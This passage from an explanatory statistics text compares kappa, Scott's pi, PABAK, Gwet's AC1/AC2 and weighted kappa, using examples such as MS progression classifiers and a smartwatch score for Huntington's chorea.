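Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than they would if their labels were unrelated. If both raters give all patients the same single label, pe is 1 and the formula becomes 0 / 0, which is why the kappa for dystonia in the children's videos was undefined.

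A rule that labels every patient relapsing-remitting without using the record would agree with the Swedish neurologists for 68.3% of patients. Its expected agreement by chance is also 68.3%, so its kappa would be 0.

### An older rule, and an error in the published table

Ramanujam and colleagues compared their tree with a rule that other researchers derived in 2016 from MSBase, an international MS register. This rule requires the EDSS to rise without a relapse, by at least 1 point from a score below 6 or by at least half a point from 6 upwards. The patient must also reach an EDSS of 4 and score at least 2 in the functional system for the nerve pathways that control movement, and a visit three or more months later must confirm the progression. In the original study, the rule matched the consensus of three neurologists for 87% of patients and detected progression more than three years before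 physicians recorded it.

The Swedish data did not include the score for the movement pathways, so the team dropped that condition. They expected this to make little difference. The adapted rule agreed with the recorded phase for 77.8% of patients:

| | MSBase rule: relapsing-remitting | MSBase rule: secondary progressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neurologist: relapsing-remitting** | 9,552 | 278 | 9,830 |
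| **Neurologist: secondary progressive** | 2,921 | 1,636 | 4,557 |
| **Total** | 12,473 | 1,914 | 14,387 |

The rule's expected agreement is 0.634, so its kappa is about 0.39. Labelling most patients relapsing-remitting would be enough to achieve much of the rule's 77.8% accuracy. The tree is 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the rule, but its kappa is nearly twice as high.

The paper's summary of accuracy appears to swap sensitivity and specificity with the two predictive values. It treats relapsing-remitting as the positive category, so sensitivity is the share of relapsing-remitting patients whom the rule labelled correctly. The counts above give a sensitivity of 97.2%, a specificity of 35.9%, a positive predictive value of 76.6% and a negative predictive value of 85.5%. The paper prints the same four numbers under the swapped names. The Canadian row seems to have the same error.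 With the printed sensitivity and specificity, the tree's accuracy in Canada would be about 83.2%, while swapping them with the predictive values gives the reported 82.0%.

The mix-up does not affect kappa, because the formula gives the same answer whichever rater is the reference, but it does change which errors explain the lower accuracy in Canada. With the figures in the right places, the tree correctly classified 83.5% of secondary progressive patients there, slightly more than the 79.9% in Sweden. But it correctly classified only 81.2% of relapsing-remitting patients, compared with 93.7% in Sweden. The loss of accuracy therefore came from labelling too many patients secondary progressive. The tree gave that label to 42% of the Canadian group, while the neurologists gave it to 36%. Kappa fell to about 0.62.

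Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the Canadian data were older, that fewer drugs may have been available, and that neurologists may have assigned the phases differently. The tree cannot adjust for these differences because it applies the same EDSS and age limits to patients in Vancouver and Stockholm.

### Three neurologists and 100 records

The study also tested how well neurologists could reproduce the register's labels. Three MS specialists from the Karolinska University Hospital independently reviewed the records of 100 patients without seeing the recorded phase. Two first used only each patient's age and latest EDSS score, and matched the register for 79% and 87% of patients. All three then used the complete history, including earlier scores and relapses, and matched the register for 85%, 83% and 85%. Their average was 84.3%, against 85% for the tree, a difference too small to be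 meaningful with 100 records.

The full history helped surprisingly little. Ramanujam and colleagues point out that hundreds of neurologists, each with slightly different habits, contributed to the register. A model trained on thousands of their decisions may learn their average practice better than any one specialist knows it. The treating neurologists had also often followed their patients for years and could have known things the records left out.

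The tree and the three specialists performed equally well on the same 100 patients. The specialists' kappa with the register, calculated from their average rates, was about 0.50, while the tree's was 0.75. The tree's kappa looks far better because it comes from the whole Swedish cohort, which had a different mix of patients from the 100 records.

The specialists' row in the paper appears to have the same figures swapped as the other two rows. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients only if the figures are swapped back, which gives a sample of 83 relapsing-remitting and 17 secondary progressive patients. In the full cohort, 32% were secondary progressive. With 17 such patients in the sample and 85 correct labels, the tree's kappa on the 100 records was at most 0.61. If the secondary progressive label was about as common in the tree's output as in the register, its kappa was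 just under 0.5, the same as the specialists'.

### The prevalence effect

Kappa depends on how common each category is, even when the percentage of agreement stays the same. Suppose two neurologists both label the same 200 patients and agree on 170 of them, or 85%.

If each neurologist puts 100 patients in each phase, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

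If each instead labels 180 patients relapsing-remitting and 20 secondary progressive, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In the second case, the neurologists agree that 165 patients are relapsing-remitting and that five are secondary progressive. But each has labelled 20 patients secondary progressive, so each rejects 15 of the other's 20 labels. This disagreement is reflected in the low kappa but obscured by the 85% overall agreement, and it should worry a researcher who needs to know whether neurologists can identify progression.

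In the Italian register study, the trial-based rule agreed with the neurologists for 91.1% of patients, higher than the Swedish tree's 89.3%. But the neurologists had labelled only 4% of patients secondary progressive, and the rule found just over a third of those patients. The kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.22.

The same property makes kappas from different clinics hard to compare. Kilem Gwet gives an example in *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2002). Two imaginary raters each correctly classify 90% of the patients in each category, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of patients at any prevalence, but kappa is 0.64 when half the patients have the condition, 0.39 when 10% do, and 0.07 when 1% do. A hospital with few patients with progressive disease could therefore report a much lower kappa than a specialist clinic with equally good neurologists.

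Kappa is uninformative, and should be ignored, when the reference puts every patient in the same category. The agreement expected by chance then always equals the observed agreement, however good or bad the model is. *Evaluation of Small and Large Language Models* (Di Maio, Stopper and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with two clinicians who rated how fit surgical patients were for an anaesthetic. In one subgroup of 47 patients, the clinicians' combined rating was the same for everyone. One model gave that rating to 80.9% of the patients and another to 19.1%, yet both had a weighted kappa (the form used for ordered categories) of 0.000.

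Kappa is unstable even before that point, as it was for tremor and tics in the children's videos. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens explain in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that small changes in the counts change kappa greatly when the categories are very unequal in size.

### When raters use the categories at different rates

Raters can also differ in how often they use a label. The Swedish neurologists labelled 31.7% of patients secondary progressive, and the MSBase rule labelled 13.3%. Statisticians call this difference bias between raters, although it does not imply that either is wrong.

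Two raters cannot agree fully if they use a label at different rates. The neurologists labelled 2,643 more patients secondary progressive than the MSBase rule did. Even if they had given that label to every patient the rule gave it to, agreement would have been only 81.6% and kappa about 0.50. The rule and the neurologists actually disagreed about 3,199 patients, so the difference in rates made more than four-fifths of the disagreement unavoidable.

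Ramanujam and colleagues report that most of the secondary progressive patients whom the rule missed had no confirmed rise in EDSS. The rule therefore identifies the secondary progressive phase much later than neurologists do. Half the patients had reached this phase by age 59.3 according to the neurologists, 60.1 according to the tree, and 66.0 according to the rule. Relaxing the rule's requirement for confirmation would thus improve its agreement with neurologists more than changing how it ranks patients.

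The effect on kappa is less obvious. For the same percentage of agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the categories at different rates, because unrelated labels would then match less often. Gwet illustrates this with two imaginary experiments, each with 100 patients and 60% agreement:

| | Both positive | Only A positive | Only B positive | Both negative | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
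| **Similar rates** (A 60%, B 70%) | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.13 |
| **Different rates** (A 60%, B 30%) | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.26 |

Gwet considers this a defect, since most researchers would expect raters with similar rates to get the higher score. But the ratings in the second experiment are more closely related. A rates as positive 83% of the cases that B rates positive and 50% of those that B rates negative. In the first experiment, the figures are 64% and 50%. Rater B in the second experiment seems to apply a stricter threshold to much the same signs, as the neurologists did in the German study of the surprise question. Kappa partly reflects this closer relationship. The higher value would mislead only a reader who took it to mean that the two raters' labels were interchangeable.

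### Scott's pi and PABAK

The alternatives to kappa considered here all have the form (po − pe) / (1 − pe) and differ only in how they calculate pe, the agreement expected by chance.

**Scott's pi**, which dates from 1955 and is older than kappa, calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates instead of their separate rates. If p is the average share of patients in one of two categories, then pe = p² + (1 − p)². For the MSBase rule, the average share labelled relapsing-remitting is 77.5%, so pe is 0.651 and pi is 0.36, slightly below the kappa of 0.39. For the tree, whose rates were close to the neurologists', pi and kappa are both 0.75. Fleiss' kappa, used for the five specialists who watched the children's videos, is an extension of pi.

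With two categories, pi is never higher than kappa, and the gap grows with the difference in how often the two raters use each category. Pi therefore suits two neurologists from the same department, whose labels ought to be interchangeable. It also suits a tool meant to replace the neurologist's label, because labelling too few patients as progressive is a fault in such a tool.

**PABAK**, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets pe at 0.5 whatever the data. The formula simplifies to 2po − 1, which gives 0.79 for the tree and 0.56 for the MSBase rule. PABAK rescales percentage agreement so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, so it adds no information to a study that already reports the percentage. It always ranks tools in the same order as raw agreement, and 85% agreement always gives 0.70, whether the neurologists agree on 85% of the progressive labels or only 25%.

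### How AC1 defines chance

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters classify clear cases correctly and with certainty, and guess the rest as if by tossing a coin. Under this model, two raters agree by chance only if at least one of them guessed. Kappa's model instead treats the two raters' labels as independent for all patients, including the clear cases. Gwet thinks this greatly overestimates chance agreement when one category dominates.

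The derivation has three steps:

1. If at least one rater guesses, the two agree half the time.
2. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so the method estimates it from how evenly they use the two categories. Very uneven use suggests little guessing, since coin tosses would pull the split towards 50:50. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is again the average share in one category.
3. Multiplying the two gives pe = 2p(1 − p).

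This pe is largest, at 0.5, when the raters split patients evenly between the two categories, and falls towards 0 as the ratings concentrate in one category. For the tree, pe is 2 × 0.693 × 0.307 = 0.425, and AC1 is (0.893 − 0.425) / 0.575 = 0.81. For the MSBase rule, AC1 is 0.66.

The table compares all four coefficients. The paper reports none of them, but they follow from its counts and rates.

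| Compared with the neurologists' recorded phase | Agreement | Kappa | Pi | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Sweden | 89.3% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Decision tree, Canada | 82.0% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MSBase rule, Sweden | 77.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Three specialists, 100 records | 84.3% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Everyone relapsing-remitting, Sweden | 68.3% | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

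The coefficients are nearly equal for the tree, which assigned labels in fairly balanced proportions, close to the neurologists'. They differ widely for the MSBase rule. AC1 is as high for the rule as for the tree in Canada, although the rule found 36% of secondary progressive patients and the tree found 84%. The hypothetical rule that uses no records has an AC1 of 0.57.

### The case for AC1 and the reply

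The main argument for AC1 is that it behaves as many researchers expect. Gwet's two imaginary raters, who are right about 90% of patients, have an AC1 and a kappa of 0.64 when half the patients have the condition. When 1% have it, their AC1 is 0.78 and their kappa is 0.07. It seems odd that two skilled raters should score close to zero merely because the condition is rare in their clinic.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, reports on pairs of raters who diagnosed personality disorders in 67 patients. One pair agreed on antisocial personality disorder for 89% of their 19 patients, but kappa was only 0.44, while AC1 was 0.87. The paper recommends AC1 because it stays close to the percentage of agreement and changes little with prevalence. Closeness to the percentage is a strange reason to recommend a measure meant to correct it for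 chance. Researchers who want that closeness could report the percentage itself, which readers understand without a formula.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is also the probability that two unrelated raters with the same rates would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. Unrelated raters agree more often when one category dominates, so a given percentage of agreement should then count for less. Kappa falls accordingly, but AC1 rises because its chance term shrinks.

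Their extreme case has two raters who each put 90% of patients in the same category. The lowest possible agreement is 80%, which occurs when the raters never put the same patient in the smaller category. Kappa is then −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. In MS, two neurologists could never both diagnose the same patient with secondary progressive disease, and their AC1 would still be higher than the MSBase rule's.

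Vach and Gerke also question Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias as the distance from a "true" reliability that he defined within his own model of certain and random ratings. AC1 is built on that model, so it unsurprisingly came closer to this value than kappa did. Vach and Gerke reject AC1 as a replacement for kappa but do not rule out a separate role for it.

The two sides sometimes interpret the same numbers differently. If no patients have progressive disease and two neurologists each wrongly label a random 10% of them progressive, the neurologists agree on 82% of patients, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Gwet argues that a coefficient of 0 is absurd when each neurologist is right 90% of the time. Vach and Gerke would reply that the absurd value is 0.78, since one neurologist's label gives no information about the other's. Both descriptions of the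 labels are correct. AC1 is high because the neurologists mostly apply the right label, and kappa is 0 because their labels do not distinguish one patient from another.

A prognosis tool exists to distinguish patients, so what kappa measures is usually more useful for validating it. AC1's model of guessing also fits a tool badly. For the Swedish tree, the formula implies that at least one of the two raters guessed for 85% of patients. The tree never guesses, because it always gives the same label to patients of the same age and EDSS, and it is hard to believe that the neurologists guessed so often. When raters split patients exactly evenly between two labels, the formula implies guessing for 100% of patients, however obvious the cases are.

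Even so, a low kappa in a sample with very few progressive patients may reflect the sample more than the tool. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) treats the coefficients as answers to different questions. It recommends choosing the main one before seeing the results and also reporting the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one other coefficient. Choosing in advance matters because a researcher could otherwise report whichever coefficient looks best. For the Italian register's rule, the same four counts give a kappa of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.90.

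### Why "substantial" agreement means little

Many papers translate a coefficient into words using the scale in Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). Negative kappas are "poor", and the range from 0 to 1 is split into five equal bands, each 0.20 wide. From lowest to highest, the bands are "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect".

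*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged their boundaries were arbitrary. The boundaries are not based on data about what happens to patients when clinicians disagree. Douglas Altman later used much the same boundaries with different labels, and a University of York statistics page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, lists both sets. A kappa of 0.15 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Altman's, and 0.75 is "substantial" on theirs and "good" on his. The York page adds that the agreement needed depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.75 might be adequate for comparing the average course of MS in two countries but not for deciding whether to stop one patient's treatment.

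The prevalence effect makes these verbal labels even less reliable. Agreement between Gwet's hypothetical raters is "substantial" when half the patients have the condition, "fair" when 10% do, and "slight" when 1% do, even though the raters' skill stays the same.

Applying Landis and Koch's categories to AC1 is even less justified, because they wrote them for kappa and AC1 is nearly always higher on the same data. With AC1 in place of kappa, the MSBase rule rises from "fair" to "substantial" and the tree from "substantial" to "almost perfect". Even the rule that labels everyone relapsing-remitting reaches "moderate" agreement. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, a study with three raters, every comparison moved up a category under AC1. One rater agreed with the senior rater on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions, which gave a "substantial" kappa of 0.63 and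 an "almost perfect" AC1 of 0.885.

Vach and Gerke say that researchers should stop using the usual kappa thresholds to interpret AC1, and a review of methods for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also calls the practice inappropriate. *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system*, a 2026 study of X-ray images, still states that the thresholds can serve as a guideline for AC1. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes that AC1 has no accepted scale of its own, and reports both coefficients so that readers can compare them.

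A better solution for two raters and two categories is to publish the four counts. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and see which patients the raters disagreed about. The counts in Ramanujam and colleagues' paper also made it possible to find the interchanged columns, which would have stayed hidden if the paper had reported only kappa and a verbal description of the agreement.

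## Measuring agreement on ordered severity scales

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. If a clinician grades a patient's involuntary movements as severe, a tool that grades them as moderate scores no better than one that finds none. This is reasonable for unordered categories, such as types of movement, but on a severity scale it ignores the size of each error, and one large error can matter more than several small ones.

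### Two tools with 70 exact matches

Suppose a clinician grades 100 patients from 0 to 3 and puts 25 in each grade. Two imaginary tools, A and B, each match the clinician's grade for 70 patients. Tool A's errors are all one grade off. For each pair of neighbouring grades, it moves five patients from the lower grade to the higher and five from the higher to the lower. Tool B puts 15 of the clinician's grade 0 patients in grade 3, and 15 of the grade 3 patients in grade 0. Chance agreement is 25% for both tools, so both have an unweighted kappa of 0.60.

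Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the difference between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that difference, so confusing 0 with 3 carries nine times the penalty of confusing 0 with 1.

The expected penalty is the average penalty when the two sets of labels are paired at random. Four equally common grades give 16 equally likely pairs, of which four match, six are one grade apart, four are two apart and two are three apart. The expected penalty is therefore (6 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 16 = 1.25 with linear weights and (6 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 9) / 16 = 2.5 with quadratic weights.

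Tool A's 30 errors count as one point each under either scheme, an average of 0.30 per patient. Its linear kappa is 1 − 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.76, and its quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.30 / 2.5 = 0.88. Tool B's errors average 0.90 with linear weights and 2.70 with quadratic weights, which gives kappas of 0.28 and −0.08. With quadratic weights, Tool B does slightly worse than if its grades had been assigned to patients at random.

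Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, expresses the same weights as partial credit. On a four-grade scale, a miss by one grade counts as 0.67 of a full match with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights. Quadratic kappa is therefore very lenient towards small errors, and a paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights omits information the reader needs. With only two categories, the choice makes no difference because every error is the same size.

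### Average error, rank correlation and the intraclass correlation

The mean absolute error, a simpler measure, is the average number of grades between the tool's label and the clinician's. It is 0.30 for Tool A and 0.90 for Tool B. It doesn't correct for chance or show the direction of errors. A tool that overrates half its patients can also score the same as one that overrates them all, if its errors are larger.

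Rank correlation measures whether two raters put patients in the same order. Spearman's version correlates the patients' ranks. Kendall's tau compares how many pairs of patients the raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Both ignore whether the grades match. If a clinician spreads patients across grades 0, 1 and 2, and a tool always answers one grade higher, the tool never matches the clinician's grade, but the rank correlation is 1.

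The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between patients. It has several versions. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, so Tool C scores 1 on it too. The absolute-agreement version counts that difference as error, so Tool C scores 0.57.

Tool C's quadratic kappa is also 0.57. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give a formula that helps explain why. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

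quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances + squared difference between the means)

Dropping the last term gives the consistency ICC, so quadratic kappa is never higher than the consistency ICC, and the two are equal when both raters have the same average. In large samples, quadratic kappa is practically the same as the absolute-agreement ICC, so reporting both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

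| | Exact matches | Mean absolute error | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool A**, neighbouring errors | 70% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **Tool B**, extremes confused | 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| **Tool C**, always one grade high | 0% | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Tool C's row shows how quadratic kappa can mislead. Many readers would call 0.57 "moderate" agreement, but the tool is wrong about every patient. Subtracting one grade would easily correct the error, but readers couldn't tell that from the coefficient alone.

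The gaps between coefficients are usually smaller in real data. In an example from De Raadt and colleagues, two observers rated one teacher on 35 items, each with four grades. Unweighted kappa was 0.61, linear kappa 0.68, quadratic kappa 0.77 and the consistency ICC 0.81. In their simulations and two real datasets, quadratic kappa and the correlation coefficients mostly led to the same conclusion, while unweighted and linear kappa were often much lower. A quadratic kappa from one study is therefore not comparable with an unweighted kappa from another.

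### AC2

AC2 is Gwet's AC1 with weights that give near misses partial credit in both observed and chance agreement. In the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data*, Gwet prefers AC2 to weighted kappa because it is more resistant to the kappa paradox. When all grades are equally common, AC2 equals weighted kappa, so Tool A's AC2 with quadratic weights is also 0.88.

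Quadratic kappa and AC2 can differ widely when one grade dominates. In Vach and Gerke's extreme case, where two raters never put the same patient in the smaller of two categories, kappa was −0.11 and AC1 was 0.76. If those categories were grades 0 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, quadratic kappa would still be −0.11, but AC2 would be 0.97. Partial credit for one-grade disagreements and the two unused grades make agreement look almost perfect on AC2.

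Like AC1, AC2 is largely unaffected by whether raters can pick out the few patients who differ from the rest, so it works better as a supplement than as the main measure. *Risk Classification Instrument for Orofacial Myofunctional Disorders*, a 2026 study of a scale for face and mouth disorders, reports Kendall's tau first and adds quadratic kappa and AC2 as checks. Quadratic kappa is the important addition, because tau would not show that a rater was consistently too severe.

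### A smartwatch score for chorea

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease, and more than 90% of patients develop chorea, which is involuntary, jerky movement. Clinicians rate chorea in each part of the body from 0 (absent) to 4 (marked and prolonged). *Longitudinal assessment of chorea in Huntington's disease using digital passive monitoring* (Lugrin, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to estimate the arm rating from the data of a smartwatch worn in everyday life.

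The watch recorded wrist acceleration 50 times a second. Software selected the periods when the wearer was sitting, standing or lying, and summarised each fortnight in about 11,000 numbers describing the strength, irregularity and frequency of movement. The final model was a linear regression on 22 of these numbers. It was trained to predict the average of the clinician's ratings for the two arms, rounded to a whole grade. Lugrin and colleagues left out grade 4 because it appeared in only 30 of about 6,500 assessments.

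The model was tested on 310 participants held out of training, with its output rounded to the nearest grade. It matched the clinician's grade for 53.1% of observations, missed by one point for 43.7%, and missed by more for 3.2%. The mean absolute error calculated from these figures is about 0.5 points. All 310 participants came from a drug trial that also supplied some of the training participants, so this was not external validation.

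Kappa on the held-out data was 0.34. The study calls this figure only "Cohen's kappa", but it appears to be quadratic, like the kappa used to choose the model, which averaged 0.39 in cross-validation. With 53.1% agreement, an unweighted kappa of 0.34 would require chance agreement of only 29%, close to the 25% expected if the four grades were equally common. Because participants were concentrated in grades 1 and 2, chance agreement of 35% to 40% seems more likely, which would give an unweighted kappa between 0.2 and 0.3.

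Lugrin and colleagues emphasise that 96.8% of estimates were within one point, and compare this with agreement between clinicians. This is weak evidence that the watch data contain information about chorea, because a rule that gave every patient a 1 would also be within one point for everyone except those rated 3, the least common grade in the analysis. That rule's kappa would be 0, so the kappa of 0.34 is better evidence.

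### Predictions pulled towards the middle

The model overestimated chorea in patients whom clinicians rated 0 or 1 and underestimated it in those rated 2 or 3. This is partly because of the scale, since any error for a patient rated 0 can only be too high. Lugrin and colleagues also blame the shortage of participants at the extremes, although they had picked more visits with rare grades for training.

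Uncertainty alone would produce the same pattern. Linear regression normally minimises squared error, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the plausible grades. If a pattern of movement is equally common in patients rated 1, 2 and 3, the model will predict 2 for all of them. The less information the inputs contain about severity, the closer the estimates move to the overall average.

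Vaughn and Justice show in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) that this compression of predictions toward the average lowers quadratic kappa. For a linear model, the predictions that maximise kappa are the least-squares predictions with each one's distance from the average divided by the maximum kappa, which equals the correlation between predictions and labels.

The smartwatch score had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the clinic ratings. For a least-squares model with an ordinary correlation of 0.42, quadratic kappa before rounding would be about 0.30. Stretching the predictions to 2.4 times their distance from their mean would raise kappa to 0.42 without adding any information about the patients. It would also raise the mean squared error from 0.82 to 1.16 times the variance of the clinic ratings, which is worse than the 1.00 obtained by giving every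 patient the average grade.

A researcher who wants the right share of patients in each grade may still prefer the stretched version. The compressed version has the smaller expected squared error for a forecast about one patient, but a patient with severe disease should know that the tool tends to underestimate how severe it is.

### The case that the score tracks change better

Despite the modest agreement, Lugrin and colleagues argue that the watch may measure progression better than the ratings it was trained on. The watch collects data for a fortnight, while a clinician sees the patient briefly every few months, and the anxiety of a visit can temporarily worsen chorea. Training on many clinicians' ratings from 18 countries should also average out individual habits, as the Swedish register may have done for MS.

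Their main evidence comes from 181 people in the placebo arm of GENERATION HD1, a trial of the drug tominersen, whose data had not been used in training. The watch score rose steadily by 0.13 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17). The clinic ratings did not change detectably at first and rose only after week 85, although dosing had stopped around week 68. In a separate study without a trial drug, clinic ratings rose more evenly, and the watch score rose by 0.15 points a year. Lugrin and colleagues conclude that a placebo effect held down the clinic ratings during the trial, but not the watch score.

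A model trained on noisy labels can in principle give steadier scores than the labels themselves, because errors that are unrelated to the inputs tend to cancel across hundreds of patients. This could greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs, which depends on the average change divided by its standard deviation, a ratio called sensitivity to change. If two measures show the same average worsening and one has half the standard deviation, a trial using that one needs about a quarter as many patients. Compression does not affect this ratio, because it shrinks the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. The watch score had the higher sensitivity to change throughout the trial.

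The score was also stable, with an average ICC of 0.90 between consecutive fortnights. That figure applies to the mean of two fortnights, and the equivalent for a single fortnight is about 0.82 (calculated). But people's arm-movement habits are also stable, so the score could be stable without measuring chorea.

Other details weaken the case. Lugrin and colleagues discarded measurements whose trend over time in the study without a trial drug was opposite to their trend across disease stages, so the score's rise in that study is not independent confirmation. Many participants also stopped wearing the watch. Of the 786 people enrolled in the main trial, 106 still supplied enough data after two years, and earlier analyses had linked adherence to disease severity. However, the score rose similarly among people with complete data to week 50.

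The score's rise of 0.13 points a year is puzzlingly fast. Lugrin and colleagues note that it is close to the 0.14 expected from earlier research on clinic ratings, but a compressed score should rise more slowly than the scale it estimates. In a least-squares model with a correlation of 0.42, the scores of patients one clinic grade apart differ by only 0.18 points on average. Even if half the variation in clinic ratings were random error, a true worsening of one grade would move the score by only about 0.35 points. Oversampling rare grades complicates this calculation, but probably not enough to remove the discrepancy. The watch may also detect other changes as the disease advances, such as slower or less frequent movement, which could explain the faster rise. Lugrin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify that the measurements came from choreic movements.

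Several kinds of evidence would test their claim:

- **A treatment that reduces chorea.** In a randomised trial, the score should fall more in treated patients than in those on placebo. Lugrin and colleagues propose a study of such treatments.
- **Better ratings of change.** Several clinicians could rate videos without knowing which visit came first. Changes in the watch score should then follow changes in their average rating patient by patient, as well as in the group average.
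- **People without the disease.** If the score rises as fast in people without the gene, it is measuring age or wear habits.
- **Later disability.** An early rise in the score should predict later loss of independence better than an early rise in the clinic rating does.

A severity score can also be built without training on clinicians' ratings. HealthDay's *Huntington disease digital motor score can enhance progression detection* (2025) describes one based on smartphone movement tests. Its developers chose measurements with desired properties and combined them using factor analysis, which looks for what the measurements have in common. Developers of such a score still need evidence that a higher value means worse disease.

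### Distances between grades

Every weighting scheme assumes something about how far apart the grades are. The numbers on an ordinal scale are only labels, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) point out in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, so any distance between them is arbitrary. Linear weights treat neighbouring grades as equally spaced. Quadratic weights do too, but they penalise each further grade of error more than the one before.

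The choice of weights can change which tool has the higher weighted kappa. Suppose Tool D misses 40 of 100 patients by one grade and Tool E misses 16 by two grades, again with four equally common grades in both sets of labels. Tool E scores higher with linear weights (0.74 against 0.68), but Tool D scores higher with quadratic weights (0.84 against 0.74). Both results are valid. They differ because linear weights count one two-grade error the same as two one-grade errors, while quadratic weights count it as worse.

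Equal spacing is especially doubtful for the EDSS. Confusing 6.0 with 7.0 means mistaking a patient who needs a cane for one who needs a wheelchair, while confusing 1.0 with 2.0 concerns mild findings on examination. Equally spaced weights give both errors the same penalty because each is one point. The scale also has no score of 0.5, so the gap between 0 and 1.0 counts as one step if the weights use the order of the grades and as two half-point steps if they use the scores.

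De Raadt and colleagues cite methodologists who advise against weighted kappa for this reason. In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) agree that it is illegitimate to assume distances between grades on an ordinal scale, and they criticise mean absolute error for doing so. Exact accuracy and rank correlation both avoid the assumption, but exact accuracy ignores the order of the grades and rank correlation does not require them to match. Amigó and colleagues instead estimate the distance between two grades from the data, treating them as farther apart when more cases fall in or between them.

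This removes the arbitrary numbers, but it is questionable for disability. If a hospital recruited more patients with scores between 6.0 and 7.0, the measured distance between needing a cane and needing a wheelchair would grow, although the difference would mean the same to each patient. It is better to base the penalties on clinical consequences before testing the tool, for example by penalizing errors more heavily when they cross a treatment threshold. Researchers can then repeat the analysis with linear and quadratic weights, and should report any change in which tool performs better.

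### The spread of patients

Much like the prevalence effect, the same errors on an ordered scale produce a lower weighted kappa or ICC when patients are more alike in severity. Tool A had a quadratic kappa of 0.88 in patients spread evenly over four grades. Suppose a trial recruits 50 patients from each of the two middle grades only, and the tool again misgrades 30 by one grade, 15 in each direction. It still has 70 exact matches and a mean absolute error of 0.30, but its quadratic kappa falls to 0.40.

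Vanbelle and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement, which is how close two sets of ratings are, from reliability, which is how well the ratings distinguish patients in a particular population. Quadratic kappa estimates reliability. The fall to 0.40 therefore reflects a real loss of reliability, because one-grade errors make patients harder to distinguish when the patients themselves differ by only one grade. But this dependence on the population makes quadratic kappa, like unweighted kappa, hard to compare across populations.

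*Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* gives an extreme case in its comparison of patients' and physicians' satisfaction ratings. On one item, 55.3% of the pairs matched exactly. In another 36.4%, the physician chose "agree" and the patient chose "strongly agree". At least 91.7% of pairs were therefore within one grade, but weighted kappa was 0.01. Most ratings fell in neighbouring categories, so there was little variation on which the two sides could agree.

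A narrower range of severity may also explain part of the drop in the smartwatch model's kappa, from 0.39 in cross-validation to 0.34 in held-out participants. The cross-validation groups included people without the Huntington's gene and people who carried it but had not yet been diagnosed. The held-out participants all came from a trial in people with manifest disease. Adding healthy people to the held-out group would probably have raised kappa without improving the model.

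Experts disagree about how serious this problem is. *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* reports that 67% of the panel setting standards for judging research on health measurements preferred weighted kappa as the reliability measure for ordinal scores. Others objected that it is hard to interpret and depends on the mix of patients. Publishing the full table addresses much of this objection, as it does with two categories.

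### Scoring probabilities over grades

A tool can give a probability for each severity grade instead of a single grade. Keeping only the most likely grade would discard the uncertainty in the prediction, so a fair test should score the probabilities themselves.

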